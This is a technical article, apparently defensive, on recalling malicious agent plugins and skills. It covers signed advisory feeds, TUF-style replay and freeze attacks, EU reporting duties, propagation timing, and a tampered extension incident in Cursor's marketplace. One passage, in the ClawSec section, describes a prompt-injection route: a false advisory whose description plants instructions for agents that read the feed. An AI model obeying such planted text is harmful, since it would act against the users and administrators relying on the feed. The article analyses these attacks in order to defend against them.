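      "action": "disable",
      "user_steps": "After disabling, replace your SSH keys."
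    }
  ]
}
```

The identifier stays the same when the registry corrects the advisory, so a company that has made an exception for that advisory can find it again. The advisory lists the registry with the plugin's name because another registry may have an unrelated invoice-reader. The `observed` entries use the same terms as the plugin's declaration, so an administrator can see that the plugin declared neither access. They describe what the release does and omit the motive, which the operator does not yet know.

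The `action` field takes one of a few fixed words, such as "warn", "disable" or "delete", because a host cannot reliably act on free text like the advice about SSH keys, which is meant for people.

The advisory's version range has a start but no end because release 2.4, which will contain the repair, does not exist yet. An open range also covers any version 2.3.1 that an intruder publishes in the meantime. When reviewers approve the repair, the registry adds `"fixed": "2.4"` and reissues the list. Without this update, hosts will disable 2.4 too.

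The expiry date applies to the list, so hosts need a newer list after it passes, but release 2.3 is still recalled. The entry for an emergency block, which one engineer may impose for 24 hours, needs its own end date. A host should lift such a block only after fetching a current list. Otherwise, an attacker could unblock the plugin by withholding the list that confirms the block.

### Matching the advisory to installed copies

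A host can look for release 2.3 by name, version or digest, but a publisher can get around each method. The table assumes the advisory has the open range shown above.

| Installed copy | Name alone | Name and version range | Archive digest | Script digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original release 2.3 | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Harmless release 2.2 | False alarm | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
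| Clone named "invoice-helper" with the same script | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Same script republished as 2.2.1 | Found | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Release 2.3 republished with one character of the script changed | Found | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Repaired code republished under the number 2.3 | False alarm | False alarm | Ignored | Ignored |

The best simple rule combines two of the columns. Let V be the affected versions, D the digests of the malicious files, and F the digests of the files in an installed copy with version v. The host disables the copy if

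(registry and name match ∧ v ∈ V) ∨ F ∩ D ≠ ∅

D should contain only harmful files. If it included a common library that release 2.3 bundles, the host would disable every other plugin that bundles it. The rule still misses a clone that has both a new name and an altered script. A registry can prevent the false alarm in the last row by never letting a publisher reuse a version number.

Version ranges are also easy to get wrong at their edges. Many package databases share the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format. In one revision of the Go programming language's code for matching versions against OSV entries, a range from 2.3 to 2.4 also matches 2.2. The code first marks 2.2 as unaffected because it comes before the first bad release, then marks it as affected because it also comes before the fixed one. An entry with no range matches every version. Before publishing an advisory, an operator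 should test it against the releases on both sides of each boundary.

### Checking that the list is genuine and current

A host that obeys a recall list gives whoever writes the list the power to disable its plugins. It should therefore make four checks before using a new list:

1. **Trusted key.** The host already holds the registry's public key, which came with the host itself. A key that arrives with the list proves nothing, because a forger could supply both.
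2. **Signature.** The host verifies the signature over the exact bytes it downloaded, before interpreting them. If it first parsed and rewrote the JSON, a change in spacing would break a valid signature. Two programs may also read a repeated field differently, so that one finds "disable" where the other finds "warn".
3. **Sequence number.** The number must be at least as high as the highest one the host has accepted before.
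4. **Expiry.** The expiry date must still be in the future.

For a list L with signature σ, sequence number n and expiry time e, a host that holds key K and last accepted number m accepts L at time t only if

Verify(K, L, σ) ∧ n ≥ m ∧ t < e

If n equals m, the two lists should also be identical.

The signature stops forged notices. A forger might want to clear release 2.3, or to disable a security plugin on thousands of machines.

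A signature does not stop replay. An attacker can save list 1841, which the registry signed before the recall, and serve it later with its valid signature. A host that has seen list 1842 rejects 1841 because its number is lower, but a newly installed host has no earlier number to compare it with.

An attacker can also withhold list 1842 from the start by answering every request with list 1841. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for distributing software updates securely, calls this an indefinite freeze attack. The expiry date limits how long the attack can go unnoticed. If list 1841 expires 24 hours after the registry issued it, the host will detect by then that its list is out of date, although it still won't have received the recall. An early version of the TUF specification acknowledges that an attacker who controls the connection can always block updates, and aims instead at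 "not allowing an inability to update to go unnoticed".

To keep expiry times short, the registry has to sign a new list regularly even when nothing has changed. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these "heartbeats" the most controversial part of TUF and describes the threat they address as fairly narrow. That may be true of ordinary updates, but the threat is more serious for a recall list because the publisher of a hostile plugin gains directly from every hour that hosts don't see the notice.

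### Separate keys and recovery from theft

Signing a list every day is easiest with a key on an online server, which is also where an intruder is most likely to steal it. TUF reduces the damage by dividing the work among four roles with separate keys. In Uptane, a standard for vehicle software built on TUF, the targets role signs digests and file sizes, while the timestamp role signs a notice of whether anything new exists. A recall feed could use the roles like this:

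| Role | What it signs | Where to keep the key | What a thief can do with this key alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that hosts should trust for each role | Offline, with several people | Nothing, if the registry requires several root signatures |
| Targets | The digest and size of the recall list | Offline, or in a secure device | Nothing, because hosts also check the next two roles |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current signed files | Online | Nothing without the timestamp key |
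| Timestamp | Which snapshot is current, with a short expiry | Online | Hide new recalls until the other files expire |

An offline targets key slows down an urgent recall because someone has to fetch it. The registry can instead delegate a narrower role to its on-call engineers, with a key that hosts accept only for disabling plugins. Someone who stole that key could cause an outage but could not distribute malicious code.

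Suppose a thief steals the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys and issues a false list that disables 50 popular plugins. The holders of the root keys then sign a new root file that names replacement keys. Hosts accept this file only if enough holders of the old root keys have signed it, and from then on they reject anything signed with the stolen keys. If the thief also has enough root keys, the registry cannot repair the feed by publishing a new root file, and each host's maker has to ship a new root key in an update.

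New keys alone may not restore the feed. The thief could have given the false list the highest sequence number the format allows, so that hosts would reject the genuine list 1843 as out of date. The Update Framework calls this a fast-forward attack. It has hosts discard their stored snapshot and timestamp files when the keys for those roles change, which restarts the count.

These rules are complicated enough for clients to get wrong. Vulners' *CVE-2025-2888* describes a bug in a TUF client called tough. When someone tried to roll tough back to an older snapshot, it stored the wrong timestamp file and could not update again until someone cleared its cache. In a recall system, the same bug would let an attacker stop a host from receiving later recalls with a single replayed snapshot, even if the replay failed.

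### When the list is stale or unreachable

A host may lack a current recall list because the registry's server is down or because an attacker is blocking access to it, and the host often cannot distinguish the two. The host should keep enforcing the recalls it already has, since an expired list still proves that the registry recalled the plugins on it. It should also refuse new installations and updates from that registry, which does not interrupt plugins already in use.

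The host must also keep trying to fetch newer files after its stored timestamp file has expired. VMware describes a test of this for TUF clients. The expired file is still useful, because the host can use its version number to recognise a replay.

Deciding whether to stop plugins that are already running is harder. Stopping them risks another outage like Firefox's, and letting them run helps an attacker who blocks the feed. The threshold for disabling a suspect plugin, C / (C + H), can also help with this decision.

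Suppose a registry recalls one plugin in 10,000 each day. After three days without a list, the chance that it has recalled invoice-reader is about 0.03%. At the earlier costs of $20 for a needless outage and $500 for avoidable harm, the threshold is 3.8%, so the host should keep the plugin running. If the machine holds SSH keys to a company's production servers, a theft might cost $100,000. The threshold is then 20 / 100,020, or 0.02%, which is below the 0.03% chance of a recall, so stopping the plugin is justified.

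This calculation assumes the failure is accidental. A single invalid signature is weak evidence of an attack, since a hotel's Wi-Fi login page can arrive in place of the list. Repeated failures on different networks are stronger evidence. A sensible default would be to continue with a visible warning and let administrators set a maximum age for the list on sensitive machines.

### Formats and feeds already in use

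The OSV format already covers part of what a plugin advisory needs. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains the format and a repository of malicious packages. Its *OSV Schema* lists that repository and GitHub's security advisories among the databases that export OSV records. Version 1.6.3 of the format added malicious packages and the "MAL" prefix for their identifiers, according to OpenSSF's *Releases*. The entry for postmark-mcp, for example, is MAL-2025-47604. GitHub's advisory database also keeps malware, mostly from npm, in a category separate from ordinary vulnerabilities.

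These databases can cover an MCP server published on npm, because an OSV entry identifies a package by its ecosystem and name. None of the databases on OpenSSF's list specialises in agent skills.

OSV has no standard place for some of the fields in invoice-reader's advisory. In Go's version of the format, an entry can state affected versions and severity but has no field for file digests. It has dates for publication, modification and withdrawal, and a registry could use the withdrawal date to reverse a false alarm. It has no expiry date or signature, so a registry would have to add those to the list that contains the entries.

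If a registry added an "action" field at the top level, a strict validator would also reject the entry, because a copy of the schema published by MONARC forbids unlisted fields there. The format provides a `database_specific` section for extra data, but a general-purpose scanner would not treat "disable" in that section as an instruction.

#### ClawSec

ClawSec, Prompt Security's add-on for OpenClaw, comes closer to a recall feed for skills. Tessl's *clawsec-suite* reproduces its documentation. The feed combines CVEs, community advisories that ClawSec has approved, and GitHub advisories that have no CVE yet. Once the user installs the add-on and enables its hook, ClawSec checks the installed skills against the feed when the agent starts and when the user opens a new session. The user can also schedule a check, which runs every six hours by default.

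If ClawSec finds a malicious skill, it recommends removal but waits for the user's explicit approval. Its installer stops when a requested skill matches an advisory and continues only after a second confirmation. If the user doesn't specify a version, any advisory that names the skill counts as a match. Requiring approval limits the damage from a false advisory, but a malicious skill keeps running until someone reads the warning.

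By default, ClawSec requires a valid signature on its advisory feed. It checks the signature against a stored key and can fall back on a copy of the feed that came with the add-on. Its documentation mentions no sequence number or expiry date. If the software has neither, an attacker could replay an old signed feed, and a user could unknowingly rely on an outdated fallback copy.

A more basic weakness is that ClawSec keeps the key in the user's skills folder and its list of exceptions among the user's own files. Release 2.3 runs with the user's privileges, so it could replace the key or add an exception for itself. A host could prevent this by keeping both where plugins cannot write.

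The text of an advisory is also a risk if an agent reads it. In a scan, ClawHub warns that entries in ClawSec's feed may influence what an agent recommends, and advises users to verify important ones. Someone who got a false community advisory approved could use its description to give instructions to every agent that read it. Ordinary code in the host should therefore act on the structured fields, without passing the description to the model.

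Few people seem to have installed the feed as a separate package. ClawHub's *clawsec feed* showed 21 current installations in April 2026, and skills.sh's *clawsec-feed* (2026) showed 240 in March. Neither number includes people who get the feed through the full suite.

#### What hosts do by default

A recall feed can work without any action by the user. Firefox, for example, automatically downloads Mozilla's blocklist, verifies its signature and disables the listed add-ons. Among agent hosts, VS Code acts by default on Microsoft's list of malicious extensions, but the list covers only extensions from Microsoft's own marketplace.

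It is unclear whether any agent host acts by default on a public advisory feed for skills or MCP servers. OpenClaw users, for example, have to add ClawSec themselves. Until hosts build this in, a company that wants automatic recalls has to write a program that reads the feeds it trusts and changes its managed settings to match.

### Reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

A plugin's maker may also have a legal duty to report what happened. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software on the EU market. Most of it applies from December 11, 2027, but its reporting duty began on September 11, 2026, and covers products that were already on sale.

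Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it without the system owner's permission. According to the text of the Act on EUR-Lex, an incident is severe if it threatens sensitive data or important functions, or if it could introduce malicious code into the product or a user's systems.

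| Event | Early warning | Fuller notification | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actively exploited vulnerability | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
| Severe incident | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within one month after the fuller notification |

If an intruder published release 2.3 through the publisher's account, the theft fits the definition of a severe incident. A publisher that learned of it at 4 p.m. on Friday, December 4 would have to send the early warning by 4 p.m. on Saturday and the fuller notification by 4 p.m. on Monday. It would probably not have to send either for a forgotten crash-reporting server.

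#### Which makers and platforms it covers

The Act applies to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, including some free ones. If the publisher gave invoice-reader away to attract customers to its paid accounting service, the Act would probably cover it. A volunteer who publishes an open-source plugin and earns nothing from it has no duty to report. Foundations and companies that support open-source projects over the long term will have reporting duties from December 11, 2027, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

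Whether the Act applies also depends on where the plugin runs. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidance from July 2026, puts browser extensions and other locally installed software within the Act. By the same reasoning, a commercial editor extension or local MCP server should be covered. A skill that consists only of written instructions is harder to classify. The Act generally excludes software that runs remotely, unless a product's manufacturer is responsible for that software and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. Most third-party connectors therefore seem to be excluded.

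The maker of a commercial, locally installed host must report attacks that exploit flaws in the host itself. This would include an attack that used Plugin4Shell, if the maker first learned of it after September 11. When the flaw is in another company's component, the maker must report it only if someone has exploited it in the maker's product.

Merely hosting software in an open repository does not make a registry responsible for it under the Act. Sorena's *FAQ item index* describes a similar exception for online marketplaces that act only as intermediaries. This leaves a gap when a plugin's author is the thief, because the author has a duty to report the theft but the registry that discovers it may not.

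A registry can report voluntarily, but the incident response team must then inform the manufacturer without undue delay. If the manufacturer is a hostile plugin author, this would warn them, so the registry should disable the plugin and save a copy before reporting.

#### Filing a report and telling users

Manufacturers file through an online platform that ENISA opened on the day the duty began. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, notes that it has no API, so someone has to complete a web form for each event. The manufacturer also has to choose the right country's response team, because a report sent to the wrong one may be invalid and may need to be resubmitted. ENISA plans to add voluntary reporting later.

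Fines for failing to report can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. The Act exempts micro and small enterprises from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, which should help many plugin publishers.

The Act requires manufacturers to tell affected users about the event and what they can do, "where appropriate in a structured, machine-readable format". This duty is separate from the report to the authorities, which does not disable any plugin. The Act sets no deadline in hours for telling users, but a response team may inform them itself if the manufacturer is too slow. An advisory like the one for invoice-reader could meet this duty, but the Act does not require manufacturers to sign it or hosts to read it.

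## How long a recall takes to reach every installation

After the advisory for release 2.3 is published, each host still has to fetch the new list and stop the plugin, which it may already have loaded. Release 2.3 may have been stealing keys for hours before the advisory came out, because someone first had to notice the theft and decide what to do about it.

### The delays that make up exposure

For a machine that already has the hostile release, the time until a recall protects it is the sum of five delays:

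exposure = detection + decision + publication + wait + application

Detection lasts from the release's first run on that machine until someone has evidence of the theft. Decision covers the review and any second approval, and publication covers signing the list and putting it online. The wait lasts until the host next checks the list, and application lasts until the plugin has stopped, which may require a reload or restart. Propagation time covers only the wait and application.

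Suppose a host checks every T hours, and the registry publishes at a moment unrelated to the host's schedule. The wait w is then equally likely to be any length from zero to T, so its average is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ w dw = T/2

If an installation checks for recalls every hour, a recall takes 30 minutes on average to reach it, and an hour at most. With a daily check, the average is 12 hours and the maximum is 24 hours.

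People who open the agent at random have no fixed schedule. If someone opens it about once every τ hours, the chance that the host has checked within t hours of publication is

1 − e^(−t/τ)

The average wait is then τ rather than τ/2, because a recall is more likely to fall in a long gap between sessions than in a short one.

### How often hosts check

According to Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings*, Claude Code fetches administrator-controlled settings from Anthropic's servers at startup and then every hour during a session. If a company's administrator disables invoice-reader in those settings, the change should reach an open session after half an hour on average.

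Claude Code applies most of these changes without a restart, but a few, such as a change of model, take effect only at the next launch. Anthropic does not list disabling a plugin among these exceptions. However, a running session normally keeps the plugins it has loaded, so an administrator should still test whether disabling a plugin stops it in an open session. Anthropic also warns that a session left open for weeks can lag behind a change. Requiring a minimum version of Claude Code does not solve this, because it only prevents outdated copies from starting and does not end open sessions.

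Users in interactive sessions have to approve settings that run shell commands before Claude Code applies them. If an administrator adds an audit script in the same change that disables invoice-reader, the recall may have to wait for each user's approval. Claude Code also drops invalid entries in the settings and applies the rest, so a mistake in the entry for invoice-reader could leave the plugin running. Anthropic recommends trying a change on a test machine first.

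According to Anthropic, Claude Code refreshes a marketplace and updates its plugins at startup, if automatic updates are on for that marketplace, and then prompts the user to reload. It has no hourly check for plugin updates, so the wait for release 2.4 depends on how often each person restarts the program. Automatic updates are off by default for third-party marketplaces, and while they are off, the wait lasts until the user asks for the update.

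#### The first seconds of a session

A check at startup may come too late to protect the session that triggers it. If Claude Code has settings saved from an earlier session, it applies them immediately and fetches the new ones in the background. On a machine last used before the recall, those settings still permit invoice-reader, so release 2.3 could load and read the SSH keys in the seconds before the new settings arrive.

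Administrators can close this gap with `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`, which makes Claude Code wait for fresh settings and exit if it cannot get them. An outage at Anthropic's server would then stop everyone in the company from starting Claude Code, so the setting mainly suits machines that hold production credentials.

If a host checks for recalls before it loads any plugin, a long propagation time can be harmless. Someone who opens the host once a week may not receive the recall for six days, but release 2.3 does nothing while the host is closed, unless it has left a program running elsewhere on the machine.

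### Pushed signals

A server can also notify clients as soon as something changes, instead of waiting for them to check. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation works this way for online accounts. When an administrator disables an account or revokes its sessions, Microsoft's identity service notifies participating services, such as Exchange Online, which then reject tokens that would otherwise have worked until they expired. According to Microsoft's documentation, this notice can take up to 15 minutes to arrive.

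This suits connectors because the service that must act on the notice is always online. It works only if that service takes part, so the accounting service behind invoice-reader would have to build something similar.

A laptop with its lid closed cannot receive a notice, so hosts on personal computers also need to check for changes regularly. Firefox uses both methods. According to Mozilla's documentation for Remote Settings, the service that distributes its add-on blocklist, a pushed notice can deliver a change to running browsers within about 10 minutes. A browser that misses the notice catches up at its next startup or daily check.

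The interval of the backup check still matters a great deal. Suppose a pushed notice takes 10 minutes to reach 90% of hosts, and the other 10% wait for a daily check. The average wait is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 720 = 81 minutes

If installations checked for recalls every hour and received no pushed notices, a recall would take an average of 30 minutes to reach them. Pushing is still better for most users in this example, but only an hourly backup check would also protect the rest.

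| Mechanism | When a change arrives | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's server-managed settings | At startup, then hourly | A closed laptop, an approval prompt, a setting that needs a new launch |
| Claude Code's plugin updates | At startup, if automatic updates are on | A session left open, or a user who does not reload |
| Firefox's add-on blocklist | Within about 10 minutes if pushed, otherwise within a day of use | A browser that misses the notice |
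| Microsoft's continuous access evaluation | Within 15 minutes | A service that does not take part |

### Recalling invoice-reader from 40,000 installations

The following figures are assumptions, chosen to show how a recall slows down. Of the 40,000 installations of invoice-reader, 70% check every hour, 20% check daily, and 7% belong to people who open the agent at random about once a week. The remaining 3% never check. The share that the recall has reached after t hours is

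R(t) = 0.70 min(t, 1) + 0.20 min(t/24, 1) + 0.07 (1 − e^(−t/168))

because a week has 168 hours.

| Time since publication | Hourly group (28,000) | Daily group (8,000) | Weekly group (2,800) | Total reached | Share of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 28,000 | 333 | 17 | 28,350 | 71% |
| 1 day | 28,000 | 8,000 | 373 | 36,373 | 91% |
| 1 week | 28,000 | 8,000 | 1,770 | 37,770 | 94% |
| 30 days | 28,000 | 8,000 | 2,761 | 38,761 | 97% |

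The recall reaches half of all installations in 42 minutes, 90% in 23 hours and 95% in almost nine days. It never passes 97%, because 1,200 installations never check. Among the installations it eventually reaches, the average wait is 15 hours, and the weekly group accounts for four-fifths of the total waiting time. An operator that announced only the 42-minute figure or only the average would give a misleading picture.

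If the hourly group checked every minute instead, the recall would protect those 28,000 installations about half an hour sooner on average, but the number protected after one hour, one day and one week would be the same. By contrast, reaching half of the installations that never check would permanently protect another 600.

The model also assumes that every host in the hourly group is running when the registry publishes. The advisory for release 2.3 is timed at 3 p.m. UTC on a Friday, when many people in Europe are about to close their laptops until Monday. The real curve would rise more slowly over that weekend, although the plugin would not run on laptops while they were closed.

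### Why some installations never receive it

The 3% in the example is invented, but Claude Code's documentation describes several ways that a real installation could end up in that group.

A pinned version or an unchanged version number keeps an installation on the old release after the publisher repairs the plugin. Publishers can easily leave the number unchanged by mistake. According to Anthropic, if a plugin's manifest and its marketplace entry give different versions, Claude Code uses the manifest's without warning. Suppose the marketplace's maintainer changes the entry from 2.3 to 2.4, but the publisher forgets to update the manifest in the repaired plugin. Claude Code still reads the version as 2.3 and does not install the repair.

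**Read-only seed directories.** Companies often run agents in containers, which start from a saved image. An administrator can put plugins in a seed directory in the image so that Claude Code does not have to download them each time. Claude Code never writes to this directory and turns off automatic updates for the marketplaces in it. If a user tries to update one by hand, the command fails with a message referring them to the administrator. Restarting does not help because every new container starts with the same copy of release 2.3. The administrator has to rebuild the image and replace the running containers.

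Users can still disable a plugin that came from a seed directory, so a managed setting that disables invoice-reader should work there too. Containers need particular attention because many run automated jobs that nobody watches, sometimes with credentials for publishing a company's software.

When Claude Code refreshes a private marketplace over HTTPS in the background, it does not use the user's saved git login by default, so the refresh fails. It then tries to download the whole marketplace again with that login, which can time out if the repository is large. Anthropic offers a setting that keeps the old catalogue when a refresh fails. Plugins keep working, but the old catalogue does not include the recall. A machine with no internet access also stays on its old catalogue.

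Users can set `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER` to stop updates to Claude Code, perhaps because a new version once broke their work. This also stops plugin updates unless they set `FORCE_AUTOUPDATE_PLUGINS` too.

A recall sent through managed settings may never take effect on some machines. Companies can deliver these settings from Anthropic's servers or through their own device-management software. By default, Claude Code takes most settings from only one of these sources, and it checks the servers first. If a company already delivers any policy from the servers, Claude Code may ignore a recall that an administrator puts in a file on each machine. Some machines skip Anthropic's servers, for example because the user reaches Claude through another cloud provider.

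Most of these installations are missing updates, but their hosts still run and often have a network connection. A recall list that the host fetches separately from plugin updates would reach many of them. It would have to override version pins and disable plugins in read-only directories without changing their files.

### The tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

On October 29, 2026, users of Cursor, a code editor based on VS Code, faced a recall that depended largely on their own actions. Cursor's *Security notice* states that the editor's own extension marketplace offered a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, a little over 11 hours. The attackers used the real extension's identifier, so users could not spot the tampered version by its name.

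The extension collected details about the computer, such as the user's name and the names of environment variables, and sent them to the attackers. It added the attackers' SSH key to the keys the machine accepted for login. It then tried to turn on remote login and open a tunnel to the attackers' server. Turning on remote login needs administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most machines, so Cursor believes the attackers could not have logged in to those machines. The extension also installed scripts outside its own folder that retried the tunnel about every 60 seconds.

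#### How the attackers got in

Cursor published its findings two weeks later in *An update on our recent security incident*. The intrusion began with an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, a company it used for training and running models. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, from storage the two companies shared. A few of those records contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to reach some of Cursor's internal tools and found more credentials.

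One of the stolen credentials let the attacker place the tampered extension directly in the cache from which Cursor's marketplace served downloads. Cursor gets its extensions from Open VSX, which never held the malicious copies, so a review of the extension there would have found nothing wrong. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports a Microsoft statement that Anthropic's own systems were not compromised either.

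The incident is evidence about recall but not about permission checks. Extensions in this kind of editor run with the editor's own permissions, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a check on declared permissions failed or could have stopped the attack. The attack did not affect the separate Cursor Marketplace, which offers agent plugins.

#### What the recall reached

Cursor removed the malicious version as soon as it detected it, blocked further downloads, and then shut down the whole extension marketplace as a precaution. It checked the other extensions and rebuilt the marketplace before reopening it. Cursor also persuaded the company hosting the attackers' server to take it offline. This was probably the most effective step for people who had already installed the extension, because it cut every machine's connection to the server at once, without users having to act.

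It did not clean those machines. Cursor sent notices by email and inside the editor, but the published accounts do not describe any automatic removal of the extension. Users had to run a command to check for the attackers' key and, if they found it, download and run a clean-up script, which needed administrator rights on Windows. Cursor also told them to replace any credentials the machine could reach, from a different computer they trusted.

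Uninstalling the extension was not enough, because the scripts outside its folder kept running. The security company Sophos gave the same warning, according to Rojas. If a host had automatically deleted only the extension's folder, an operator might have recorded a successful removal while the machine was still trying to contact the attackers every minute.

| Delay | In the Cursor incident |
|---|---|
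| Detection | Up to about 11 hours |
| Decision | Very short for the marketplace, since Cursor removed the extension on detecting it |
| Publication | A notice on the same day, corrected the next day |
| Wait | Until each user saw the notice, the email or a news report |
| Application | Until the user ran the script and replaced credentials |

#### A correction to the notice

The first notice listed only version 2.1.313. Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, the Japanese edition of the notice as updated at 11:30 a.m. on October 30, also lists version 2.1.312. Someone with version 2.1.312 could reasonably have concluded that the first notice did not apply to them. The correction came about 22 hours after the extension was removed from the marketplace.

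The update also changed the digests. The first notice listed a Windows archive as version 2.1.313, but the update lists that archive's digest under 2.1.312 and gives a new digest for 2.1.313. A program that searched for the original digest would have found 2.1.312, which the first notice did not name, and missed 2.1.313. This is another reason to match on both versions and digests, and hosts must keep checking for corrections after acting on an advisory.

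#### How many people received it

Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users may have received the extension, based on requests for particular cached versions. The first notice called these users "affected", which was too strong. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) points out that the figure counts potential deliveries, not confirmed infections. Cursor has not said how many of these users ran the clean-up script, so nobody outside the company can tell how complete the recall was.

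### Why faster checks save little after slow detection

Suppose Cursor's editor had checked a list of recalled extensions every hour and removed them completely. Someone who installed the tampered extension at the start would have been exposed for about 11 hours before detection, and then for another 30 minutes on average. If the editor had checked every minute, the average wait would have fallen to 30 seconds:

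| Checking interval | Detection | Average wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 11 hours | 30 minutes | 11 hours 30 minutes |
| Every minute | 11 hours | 30 seconds | 11 hours 30 seconds |

Checking 60 times as often saves 29.5 minutes, or about 4% of the total. Detecting the attack in half the time would save five and a half hours.

More frequent checks also increase the load on the server. If 40,000 hosts were open all day, hourly checks would produce 960,000 requests a day and checks every minute would produce 57.6 million. Most of the responses would contain nothing new.

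Faster checks help people more when they install a hostile release shortly before its discovery. Someone who installed the tampered extension at 1:30 p.m. had it for only five minutes before Cursor removed it from the marketplace, so the wait for an hourly check would make up most of that person's exposure. If installations had been spread evenly over the 11 hours, about one in 22 would have occurred in the last half hour. For a registry that usually takes hours to detect an attack, an hourly check is probably frequent enough, and detection should be improved next.

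No interval helps if the release does its damage immediately, and release 2.3 needs only one run to steal an SSH key.

### Older evidence from phones and browsers

It is unclear how long recalled agent plugins stay on users' machines, but some older measurements exist for other systems. *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* (Shen, Vervier and Stringhini, 2022) studied harmful apps on the phones of 11.7 million customers of a mobile security company in 2019 and 2020. On Android, the company's product could warn users about a harmful app but not remove it automatically. The apps stayed on phones for an average of 24 days after detection.

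That delay is more than 1,000 times the average wait for an hourly check. It is measured from the warning on each phone, not from the app's removal from a store, so it mainly shows how slowly people respond to warnings. Cursor's users may have acted faster, because they were developers and the incident was in the news. Even so, the result is a good reason not to rely on users to carry out a recall.

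The same researchers found that harmful apps lasted an average of 77 days on Google Play and 34 days on other stores. Apps removed from one store sometimes reappeared on another.

For Chrome extensions, the available figure covers the time before removal from the store. Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024) found in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* that extensions containing malware had stayed in the store for an average of about 380 days. This shows slow detection, but not how long installed copies survived after removal. Chrome disables known malware automatically, so installed copies should stop working much sooner after a recall than the Android apps did, as long as people keep using the browser.

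### Measuring completion

An operator can measure how complete a recall is by dividing the removals it has confirmed by the installations it knows about:

completion = confirmed removals / known installations

Suppose the registry knows of 40,000 installations of invoice-reader. A week after the recall, hosts on 32,000 machines have reported their status, and 31,000 of those confirm that release 2.3 is gone. Completion is 31,000 / 40,000, or 77.5%. Dividing by the 32,000 machines that reported would give 97%, but would leave out the machines that the recall is most likely to have missed. Anywhere from none to all of the other 8,000 might still be running the plugin, so the true share lies between 77.5% and 97.5%. The operator should publish both figures.

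#### Counting installations

Download counts give a poor estimate of the number of known installations, as the postmark-mcp estimates showed. Records of who requested the hostile version are better, and Cursor used these to set its limit of 5,000. A company can get a still more accurate count by searching its own machines and container images for the plugin's name and file digests.

The operator should list all known installations when it publishes the recall and add any it finds later. It should keep machines that stop responding on the list, because dropping them would raise the completion rate without removing the plugin from any machine. These machines may have new owners, or they may be unused with the recalled release still installed. Copies on mirrors or in shared folders may never be counted, so even a 100% completion rate would cover only the known installations.

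#### Confirming a removal

A host that has downloaded the recall list may not have acted on it. Claude Code's `claude doctor` command shows whether a machine loaded managed settings, failed to fetch them, or skipped the fetch. This helps an administrator find machines that the recall did not reach, but it does not prove that the plugin has stopped. To show that, the host must report that it no longer loads release 2.3 and that none of the plugin's processes are running.

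Some plugins leave other changes behind, and a confirmation should cover those too. Cursor's clean-up scripts end with an error code if any part of the malware remains, so a company can run them on all its machines and collect the results. Its quick check looks only for the attackers' SSH key and reports the machine as unaffected if the key is missing. A user who had deleted the key by hand would see that message even while the malware's scripts kept running.

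A plugin that ran with the user's full access could also falsify the report. To check for this, an operator can inspect a random sample of the machines reported as clean, using a tool that the plugin could not have altered. If 200 inspections find release 2.3 on 10 machines, about 5% of the confirmations are probably wrong, and the operator should lower the completion figure accordingly.

The operator should record replaced SSH keys separately, because removing release 2.3 does not disable a stolen key. It should also keep the advisory in force after completion stops rising. Someone may restore a backup or start an old container image months later, and the host will need the advisory to disable release 2.3 again.
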